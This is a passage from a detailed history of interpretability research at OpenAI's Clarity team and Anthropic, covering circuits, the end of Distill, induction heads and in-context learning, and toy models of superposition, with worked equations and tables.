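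The group replied that many of these papers made more cautious claims than people's retellings suggested, and that the two sides lacked precise terms for their disagreement. In ordinary language, a texture detector that usually fires on dogs is hard to distinguish from a dog detector. The group offered curve detectors as a case where both sides could look at the same neurons and say exactly what they disputed. This approach is better suited to showing whether such neurons exist than whether they matter. The thread's best evidence that they matter was that removing the dog-head neuron changed the network's answers.

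Another objection was that the group had chosen its examples because they were easy. The group said it had picked curves partly because they are simple to draw and close to the input, so success with them does not guarantee success with neurons in later layers. *Zoom In* relied on the group's wider experience. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, the group believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases a mixture of neurons, was understandable. Outsiders could at least look up any neuron in Microscope.

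A related worry was that people would find only the features they had already thought of. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) partly answered this. Biologists had found curve detectors in animals long before, but Olah said he had never heard anyone predict high-low frequency detectors. Once the group understood them, their use seemed obvious, because a change from sharp detail to a blurred background often marks an object's edge.

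Some judgements remained subjective. Neuron 4a:406 at first appeared to be a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues called it a detector for tilted circles. They presented it as an example of how interpretation can depend on the interpreter. Either description is defensible because the network is moving from abstract shapes to objects in layer 4a.

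The most serious practical objection was how much labour the work took. Cammarata and colleagues had expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They replied in *Curve Detectors* that most of this time went into details, and they had understood the basics at first glance from a feature visualization and a few photographs. That reply looks weaker after the Tübingen experiments later in 2021, in which such pictures gave people little help.

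Size was also a problem. Olah acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic partly because recurring patterns such as equivariance could make a network many times simpler to describe, and because society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough. He also hoped that researchers could eventually study larger structures, as biologists study tissues as well as cells. Shah, who admired the thread, wondered whether equivariance would help with language, since words have no obvious counterpart to a curve rotated by 30 degrees.

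## The move to Anthropic and the end of Distill, 2021

By the time Olah defended circuits research on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021, he had left OpenAI to start Anthropic with Amodei and others. Amodei has written that the founders made interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and moved it from images to language. Olah thought researchers had to work with the largest models, and his new colleagues were building the systems to train them. He left almost all of his old team behind. In July, he and his fellow editors closed Distill to new papers.

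### Who moved and who didn't

Olah and the Clarity team were still publishing together in early 2021. ML Anthology lists six Distill papers he wrote with them that year, and the last Circuits article came out in April. In December, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Anthropic's first paper on how language models compute their answers. Of its 25 authors, only Olah came from Clarity.

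The table compares the Circuits thread with that paper and with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines one of Anthropic's commercial models.

| Name | Circuits thread, 2020–2021 | Anthropic paper, December 2021 | Anthropic paper, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Author | Author | Author |
| Shan Carter | Author | – | Author |
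| Nick Cammarata | Author | Thanked for comments and support | – |
| Gabriel Goh | Author | Thanked for comments and support | – |
| Chelsea Voss | Author | Thanked for comments and support | – |
| Michael Petrov | Author | – | – |
| Ludwig Schubert | Author | – | – |
| Nelson Elhage | – | Author | – |
| Neel Nanda | – | Author | – |
| Catherine Olsson | – | Author | – |
| Tom Henighan | – | Author | Author |

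A paper's author list may not include everyone who works at the company, so Carter could have joined Anthropic at any time before March 2025, and Elhage and Olsson may still have worked there then.

Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and Olah developed the theory in the 2021 paper over about a year. Olsson catalogued dozens of neurons and attention heads, Nanda improved the account of how heads work together, and Elhage wrote the most important piece of software. Henighan helped build the model training systems and run the computing cluster. Olah led the project and wrote the first draft.

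Nanda had left Anthropic by February 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (2023) introduced him as an independent researcher. By January 2025 he was at Google DeepMind, the affiliation he gave in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). He was still working with Anthropic staff, three of whom co-authored that paper.

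Cammarata remained at OpenAI, where in 2023 he started a project to label neurons automatically with software, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). He had left by August 2024, when Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, quoted him as "formerly at OpenAI" in support of Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, but did not list him as staff. By May 2025 he was the first author of a research post that Goodfire published. In October 2026, when he and Nanda publicly disagreed about whether neurons are readable, Cammarata worked at Goodfire and Nanda led interpretability at Google DeepMind.

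### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, the editors announced that the journal would pause for a year and perhaps indefinitely. Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the explanation in Distill (2021). Distill was founded on the theory that publishing interactive articles in a real journal would earn their authors academic credit, but after four years the editors no longer believed it. More open-minded institutions gave credit to good articles wherever they appeared, and journal publication made no difference to the others. The main obstacle for authors was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that interactive articles require.

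The editors were also still judging articles they had helped improve. Some authors offered them co-authorship in return, which would have made them judges of their own work. Critics already saw the editors' own articles as a sign of corruption, and the editors had held back several of their own that they thought readers would value.

Distill's editors were all volunteers with other jobs. More than one had burned out, and reviews had slowed. They decided against handing the journal to others because they wanted to preserve its character, and they worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage anyone from starting something better.

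They recommended self-publication for most papers. They granted that peer review can catch errors, give advice to junior researchers and make rival groups answer each other's criticism, but they doubted that journals did these things well enough to be worthwhile. Distill's published discussions of disputed papers had shown them that reviewers work much harder when they think a paper matters, so they suggested concentrating review on important and controversial work.

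This is a good argument against running a journal on volunteers, but a weaker one against review, because the editors gave no figures on how many mistakes their reviewers had caught. By their own standard, a paper announcing a new way to read language models would have been a strong candidate for review.

### A website in place of a journal

The replacement, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, went online in December 2021. Its creators wrote that they would previously have submitted their work to Distill. Instead they followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who had published the World Models project as its own website. They released the first paper with exercises, rough video talks and descriptions of two software tools. They also listed the earlier Circuits thread on the site as the work they were building on.

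The site soon held long papers, informal notes and, from May 2023, collections of small results called "Circuits Updates", which came out every month in early 2024. In Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper, and explained that some were too minor ever to become papers.

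The June update includes an experiment on summarizing a model's internal activity over a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token at a time. The researchers studied Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from outside Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to judge the summaries. Sonnet preferred the new kind as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the new summaries and 95% with the old ones. A journal might have wanted more before publishing this, but researchers trying the same idea can use the numbers immediately.

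### Tools for models that don't fit on one computer

InceptionV1 is small enough for anyone to run in a browser notebook, but the largest language models are too big for a single computer. A researcher who wants the activations of one layer may first have to find out which machine holds that layer. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the program that Anthropic's researchers used to deal with this problem.

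1. A researcher starts a server by giving it a name and the location of a trained model. The program works out how many graphics processors it needs and runs one process on each.
2. The researcher connects to the server from an ordinary notebook and chooses a "probe point", a named place in the model such as the output of the neurons in layer 4.
3. The researcher attaches a short function to that point and sends some text through the model. The first process passes the request to all the others, and they carry it out in step.
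4. When the calculation reaches the probe point, the function receives the activations there. It can save them, or it can change them, for example by setting one neuron to zero to see how the model's prediction changes.

Running the function on the server also avoids moving huge amounts of data. Suppose a layer has 50,000 neurons and a researcher wants the ten tokens that activate each one most, out of a million texts of 1,000 tokens each. The layer produces 50 trillion activations, but a function on the server can keep a running top ten for each neuron and send back only 500,000 of them.

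The program was only about 1,000 lines long, though it relied on much larger systems that Anthropic already had. The interpretability team came to use it for almost everything, including small models, because a server could keep a popular model loaded. Other teams began using it too.

Elhage and Olsson used Garcon to build an internal website where colleagues could look up the texts that activate a neuron, or edit a sentence and watch the activations change. The Clarity team had already found this kind of browsing useful. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported that Olah noticed related neurons clustering in particular branches of InceptionV1 only because an early version of Microscope made them easy to look through. In layer 3b, all 30 neurons that respond to curves and related shapes are in one branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 channels.

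Olah wrote the second tool, Anthropic's *PySvelte*, to make interactive diagrams easier to produce. Researchers train and study networks in the programming language Python, but interactive web pages run on JavaScript. With PySvelte, one person writes a diagram in Svelte, a system for building web pages, and colleagues who know nothing about web programming can call it from Python with their own data and publish the result as a page. Anthropic released the code with a warning that it was "totally unsupported", and made the repository read-only a day after the launch.

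Both tools continued practices from Google and OpenAI, but they were less useful to outsiders. Lucid came with notebooks that anyone could run, and Microscope was open to the public. Anthropic described Garcon publicly but did not release the code, which depended heavily on the company's own systems. Anthropic offered to talk to other laboratories that wanted to build something similar. In 2025, however, it released tools for tracing computations in small models with public weights, such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

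### What self-publication gained and lost

Anthropic's researchers could now publish as soon as they were ready, at any length, and with interactive diagrams. Distill's editors had pointed out that arXiv, where many machine learning researchers post their papers, accepted only PDFs, so a version there would lose the interactive parts. Some readers value these parts, and the programmer Willison (2025) was delighted that two papers Anthropic published in March 2025 were web pages rather than PDFs.

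Publishing on the web also let Elhage and colleagues correct a diagram in place. The diagram showed how strongly attention heads in one layer feed into heads in the next. To measure this, they multiplied several matrices (grids of numbers) and computed the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, their software moved the matrix at one end of the product to the other end. This doesn't change the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let A be a 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and B one with a 1 in the top right and zeros elsewhere. AB and BA both have trace 0, but AB contains a single 1, so its norm is 1, while BA is all zeros, so its norm is 0.

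Olah added an explanation of the bug to the page, with the old and new diagrams. The main connection the group had reported remained, but attention heads worked together more than the group had thought. Journal reviewers could easily have missed the mistake too, since they would have had to examine the software as well as the article.

The Circuits thread at Distill had also carried comments by outside experts. Voss and colleagues had compared their clusters of neurons to regions of the brain while admitting that they were not neuroscientists. Below the article, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes of the University of Edinburgh explained that the result was surprising because many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism, but the networks had specialized without such mechanisms.

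Anthropic copied this idea and added a section for comments and replications to its articles. For the first paper, the section contains only Olah's own additions, the correction and a summary of later research. Outsiders, including Evan Hubinger and the Google researcher Martin Wattenberg, advised the authors before publication, but readers cannot see what the advisers objected to. Distill's editors could print an objection that an author had ignored, which no outsider can do on Anthropic's site.

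Distill's editors had expected that people from other institutions might be reluctant to collaborate on a site that seemed to belong to someone else, so they wanted papers to appear on a neutral one. Anthropic's site has its own name, and the site's founders hoped to include work with other institutions, but most of the papers on it have been Anthropic's own.

### A company programme

Clarity was a small team at OpenAI that mainly studied a network Google had made public. Anthropic's 2021 paper, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits," listed Amodei and the people who trained the company's models among its authors. It stated that access to those models made all of their interpretability research possible. The paper examined only tiny transformers, but it reported that experiments on large ones had informed the theory. Outsiders could not repeat those experiments.

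The stated purpose also changed. *Zoom In* had mostly argued that neurons and their connections deserve serious scientific study. Elhage and colleagues opened with the risk of harmful behaviour in language models, and hoped that reverse engineering might reveal safety problems in powerful models before anyone built them.

Amodei described interpretability as a founding priority in a 2025 essay, when he had a company to promote, but the 2021 author list and the early investment in Garcon support his account. In the same essay, he set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it. Fortune (2026) reported that Olah was still leading the research in June 2026 and had spoken at the Vatican beside Pope Leo XIV when the Pope presented an encyclical on the dangers of AI. Anthropic now has a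 business interest in the success of this research, and publishes much of it on a site where the company decides which criticism to print.

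## Applying the method to transformers, 2021–2022

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper that opened Anthropic's new site in December 2021, had the same aim as the Circuits thread but used far simpler networks. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and left out the MLP layers because they had made little progress with them. In these models, Olah discovered the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A second paper, in March 2022, argued that induction heads might explain much larger models' ability to learn from their prompts. Researchers are still working out how far that is true.

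### Why the image methods did not carry over

Feature visualization depends on changing pixels by small amounts. Text cannot be changed this way, because every token is one entry in a fixed list of perhaps 50,000, and there are no tokens partway between "cat" and "dog". A computer can adjust the vector that represents "cat", but the result usually matches no token, so nobody can read it. Researchers are left to guess what a neuron detects from the texts that activate it most, an approach Erhan and colleagues had set out to avoid in 2009.

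Weights were also harder to interpret in transformers. In InceptionV1, a researcher can see a curve in the 25 weights between two channels because those weights connect the same relative positions in every image. An attention head computes which positions to connect separately for each text, so it has no fixed grid of weights between positions to inspect.

The neurons were also harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect interpretable neurons in the MLP layers, but found it hard to form any hypothesis about most of them. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through a model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The group suspected that superposition was the cause and made it the subject of its next papers, but for the time being it concentrated on attention.

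### Where a head looks and what it copies

A transformer looks up each token's starting vector in a table, the embedding matrix W_E. Each layer reads the residual stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. A last matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into logits, which are the scores for every possible next token before the softmax.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a researcher can connect two distant layers by multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix. The Clarity team had done the same for the curve detectors, but had to ignore a step that the residual stream doesn't have. Elhage's group did ignore a different step, a rescaling called layer normalization.

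The residual stream is hard to interpret directly. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them write to it. Its individual dimensions also need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix to match without changing what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues therefore tried to express everything in terms of the input and output tokens.

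An attention head calculates two things. For the vector xᵢ at position i, it scores every position j up to i, and then it copies information from the positions with high scores:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

output at i = W_O × Σⱼ A[i, j] W_V xⱼ

A[i, j] is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. A softmax turns the scores into these shares, which add up to one. W_Q xᵢ is called the query and W_K xⱼ the key. The four matrices act only in pairs. W_Q and W_K together determine where the head looks, and the group called this pair the QK circuit. W_V and W_O, which the group called the OV circuit, determine what the head copies from there and how this affects the output.

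A researcher can study the two circuits separately. If they record the attention weights for a text and hold them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a weighted sum of contributions from the text's tokens, which is easy to break down.

### Models with no layers and with one

The simplest transformer has no layers at all. It looks up a token's vector and converts it straight into logits:

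logits = W_U W_E t

Here t is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere. The product W_U W_E is a table with one row and one column per token. The model's only input is the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other one, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Adding one attention layer changes the model to W_U × (1 + heads) × W_E, and multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path from an input token to the output:

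logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰ[i, j] (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

The first term is the table from the model with no layers. Each head h adds a second table, W_U W_OVʰ W_E, which lists how much attending to a given token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. A third table, W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E, determines how strongly one token attends to another. A researcher can look up three tokens in the second and third tables: the earlier token that the head attends to, the current token, and the next token whose score changes. The group called such a triple a skip-trigram.

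The tables also revealed a mistake caused by the model's design. Suppose a head raises the chance of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV table depends only on the earlier token, "keep", so the head must also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors by reading the weights.

Most heads in the one-layer model used their capacity for copying, meaning that they raised the score of whatever token they attended to. The group measured this with the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue indicates a mixture of tokens that raises its own scores, and a random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads. The group acknowledged that the measure is imperfect, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some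 tokens' own scores.

Whether anyone then understood the one-layer model depends partly on the definition of understanding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single table of token pairs has 2.5 billion entries. The group compared its understanding to that of a person with a huge database, who can look up any entry but cannot hold them all in mind.

### An induction head, step by step

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads can use what the first layer's heads wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues called this composition and distinguished three forms, depending on whether the earlier head's output feeds the later head's query, its key or the information the later head copies. Without composition, a second layer would only add more skip-trigrams.

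Composition of keys turned out to matter most. In a one-layer model, a key describes the token at its own position and nothing about its neighbours. If the text is A B C A, a head at the final A can look for tokens that generally follow A in the training data, but it can't find the token that followed A in this text. Two heads together can:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. Position 2 now holds B along with the note "the previous token was A". Position 3 holds C and "the previous token was B", and position 4 holds A and "the previous token was C".
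2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A.
3. It forms its keys from the notes, so the only key that matches is at position 2. Suppose that a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0. After the softmax, position 2 receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3), or about 99% of the attention.
4. The OV circuit copies the token at position 2, which is B. If full attention to a token raises its logit by 5, the logit of B goes up by about 4.96, and the model predicts B.

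An induction head works whatever tokens A and B are. To test this, the group gave the model random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The group also checked the weights. If the explanation is right, the matching table and the copying table should both have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads stood out from the other heads on both measures.

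This result is stronger than most of the work on InceptionV1 because it connects a behaviour to weights and holds on inputs unlike the training data. The circuit is a little more complicated in real models. The corrected composition diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. In GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, the group saw signs of a different method, in which the first head finds the earlier A and copies its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one.

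### The abrupt change in training

Large language models can adapt to a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads are responsible for most of it. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer toy models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and saved copies of each during training.

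The larger models had MLP layers, so the researchers could not read their weights in the way described above and instead defined induction heads by behaviour. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's logit.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token of a text and its loss at the 500th. A bigger difference means the model gains more from the text it has already read. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, then jumped to around 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, a difference of 0.4 means this probability is typically 1.5 times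 as high at the later position. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither the jump nor the bump.

The change was visible in predictions of single words. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had until then always preceded "Dursley".

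### Six arguments and their grades

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues gave five more arguments and graded each one. The table shows their grades for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
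| A change of design shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Switching off the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| The same heads also do more abstract things | – | – | Plausibility |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |
| **Overall** | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

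For the change of design, they let every head mix the key of each token with the key of the token before it:

kⱼ ← s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) tested a transformer in which each attention head's key for a token is mixed with its key for the previous token. The model learns the mixing proportion, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. This gives a single layer the information about the previous token that normally comes from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and two-layer models did so earlier in training than before.

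More than 50,000 tests that switched off heads showed that nearly all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads. The researchers had no such tests for the large models, so they offered examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One induction head attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens, so the researchers suggested that induction heads perform a looser kind of matching, in which a pair of tokens need only resemble an earlier pair.

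The overall grade for large models seems generous. It depends mainly on the first argument, and the large models had only about 15 saved copies each, so a coincidence in timing would be less surprising. The researchers themselves suggested that the abrupt change might instead be the point at which a model first learns to combine layers, and large models can combine them in many ways besides induction.

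"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. After the abrupt change early in training when induction heads form, this score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. The score therefore doesn't capture everything people mean by in-context learning, since large models are better at it than two-layer ones.

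This time the article included comments from invited outsiders. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had trained his own two-layer models and replaced the heads' attention with the simple rules they were supposed to follow. The rule for the previous-token head kept 99% of the head's benefit to the model. The rule for the induction head kept about 65%, or about 75% when it also looked for matches of two tokens in a row. These results came close to Goh's 2019 standard that an explanation should be able to replace the part it explains, but they left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

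### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples, as when a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals, followed by an eleventh country. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose the loss difference because it did not depend on picking particular tasks. That choice proved very important three years later.

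Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts. They scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. For example, if the task was to name a country's capital and the probability of the right capital rose from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scored 0.15.

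The researchers tested 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the 2% of heads that scored highest as induction heads and the 2% that scored highest as function-vector heads had none in common, though heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing function-vector heads badly damaged the models' ability to learn from examples. Removing induction heads also seemed to hurt, but when the researchers spared those that were also function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. On the 2022 measure of in-context learning, however, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

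This undermines the broad version of the 2022 claim, at least for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't undermine Olsson and colleagues' experiments on small models. The smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested relied about equally on both types of head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in models with added or repeated layers. Function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, and induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens.

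Induction heads may still help function-vector heads form. Yin and Steinhardt saw some heads change from induction heads into function-vector heads during training, but none change in the other direction. They speculated that the simpler mechanism helps the more abstract one develop. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested a related idea by training a model only on tokens that an induction circuit could not have predicted. The model copied much less and the abrupt change disappeared, yet it still learned to do tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Since some copying remained, the experiment doesn't prove that induction is unnecessary, but it weakens the argument that one ability depends on the other because they appear together.

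On tasks that involve repeating a sequence, induction heads look much more important. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences, and severely weakened a model of 3 billion. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that models without their strongest induction heads were worse at recalling a list in order. Both papers compared these effects with those of removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt's result suggests that this comparison can lead researchers to attribute the effects of function-vector heads to induction heads, although this seems least likely for simple repetition.

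Other researchers have revised the account of the mechanism. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer circuit can do more than strict copying. If a match in the example above scored 1 instead of 6, position 2 would receive only 48% of the attention, and the head would blend the exact match with evidence from the rest of the text. Older language models used a similar blend to handle phrases that were rare in their training data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows for a simplified transformer and task that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

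### The framework in terms of features

Olah returned to the 2021 paper in a July 2025 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. When he and his colleagues wrote the paper, they had no way to extract features that a model stores in superposition, so they described heads using the eigenvalues of large tables. The note describes the same heads as operations on features. If X is a feature, such as "this token is *Barack*", then prev(X) means that X was true of the previous token, and say(X) makes the model produce a token with that feature.

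- A copying head turns X into say(X).
- A previous-token head turns X into prev(X).
- An induction head also turns X into say(X), but its QK circuit looks for positions with prev(X) when the current token has X.

An induction head can also match on tokens before the current one. If the previous token had feature Y, the head attends more to positions where Y occurred two tokens earlier. This is similar to the longer matches that Scherlis had to add to his rule.

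The note also explains why the eigenvalue test worked. In a small model, the embeddings are a rough list of the simplest X features, and W_U is a rough list of the say(X) features. A copying head links each X to its own say(X), so the table between the two lists has its large positive numbers along the diagonal, which makes the eigenvalues positive. The note reports no new experiments, but its vocabulary can describe heads that copy something more general than a token, such as whether a noun is plural, which the token tables could not describe neatly.

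### What the method cost

Reading the circuits this clearly required models too small for practical use. Elhage and colleagues analyzed one- and two-layer models, while GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 96 layers. The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. In the two-layer model, the group could ignore paths through two heads in a row because they had little effect on predictions, but it expected such paths to matter more in larger models.

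Leaving out the MLP layers was the greater limitation. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so the group estimated that its approach could explain less than the remaining third. Researchers can still use the equations to find which tokens excite a given MLP neuron in a one-layer model, and which next tokens that neuron makes more likely. This is useful only if the neuron has an identifiable meaning, and the group had found few neurons that did.

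## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2022–2024

Olah's group spent the next two years on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. They suspected that it made the MLP layers unreadable. They produced superposition in a network small enough to check, tried to build language models without it, and then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. In May 2024 they reported using this method to find millions of features in one of Anthropic's commercial models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

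### A toy network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to prove that two of them share a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got round this by making up the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild the original:

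h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the usual name for replacing negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of biases. W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back along the direction it used to store it. Training minimizes

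L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all features and inputs

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The researchers built three assumptions about real data into their experiment: there are more useful features than neurons, some features matter more than others, and most features are absent most of the time. For example, most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King.

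### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in a single number. It can keep only the first feature, with W = [1, 0], or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. In the second arrangement h = x₁ − x₂, and if the biases are zero the outputs are

x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For the input (0.8, 0), h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. For (0, 0.5), h is −0.5 and the outputs are 0 and 0.5. Both outputs match their inputs exactly, because the sign of h shows which feature is present when only one is. When both are present, the outputs are wrong. For (0.8, 0.5), h is 0.3, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and the squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

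Without the ReLU to set negative numbers to zero, the input (0.8, 0) would come back as (0.8, −0.8). Elhage and colleagues explained that a network without this step never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Whether sharing a dimension lowers the loss depends on how often both features are active at once. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. A network that represents only the first feature minimizes its loss by always outputting the second feature's average value, which gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. A network that shares the dimension makes errors only when both features are active, and its average loss is p²/3.

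| Chance that each feature is active | Loss when the network ignores the second feature | Loss when the two features share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two losses are equal when p is 4/7, or about 57%. (A trained network could do slightly better than the values in the last column by adjusting its biases.) The better choice also depends on the features' relative importance. When each feature is active 10% of the time, ignoring the second is better only if it is less than about 6% as important as the first.

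The best arrangement therefore switches abruptly as features become rarer, at the point where the two arrangements' losses cross. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change. They trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries like those they had calculated.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the arrangements become geometric figures. In one experiment, a network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network represented the two most important features in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the four most important formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, all five formed a pentagon.

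In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so about 0.31 of each feature's strength leaks into each neighbour. The network removes the leak with a negative bias. Suppose each direction has length 1.2 and each bias is −0.445. A feature at full strength then produces 1.44 − 0.445, or about 1, and each neighbour receives 0.31 × 1.44 − 0.445, or about 0. But a feature at half strength comes back as 0.275 instead of 0.5, so representing the extra features makes the recovered values less accurate.

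To find such figures in larger networks, the researchers calculated what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For a feature in an opposite pair, D is 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. For one in a triangle, it is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. When the researchers trained networks to store 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered at a few fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms, which have eight corners. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another.

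The researchers also started with five features arranged in a regular pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and made one rarer. The other four moved towards it, since it needed less room. Once it was rare enough, they formed two opposite pairs and the network stopped storing the rare feature.

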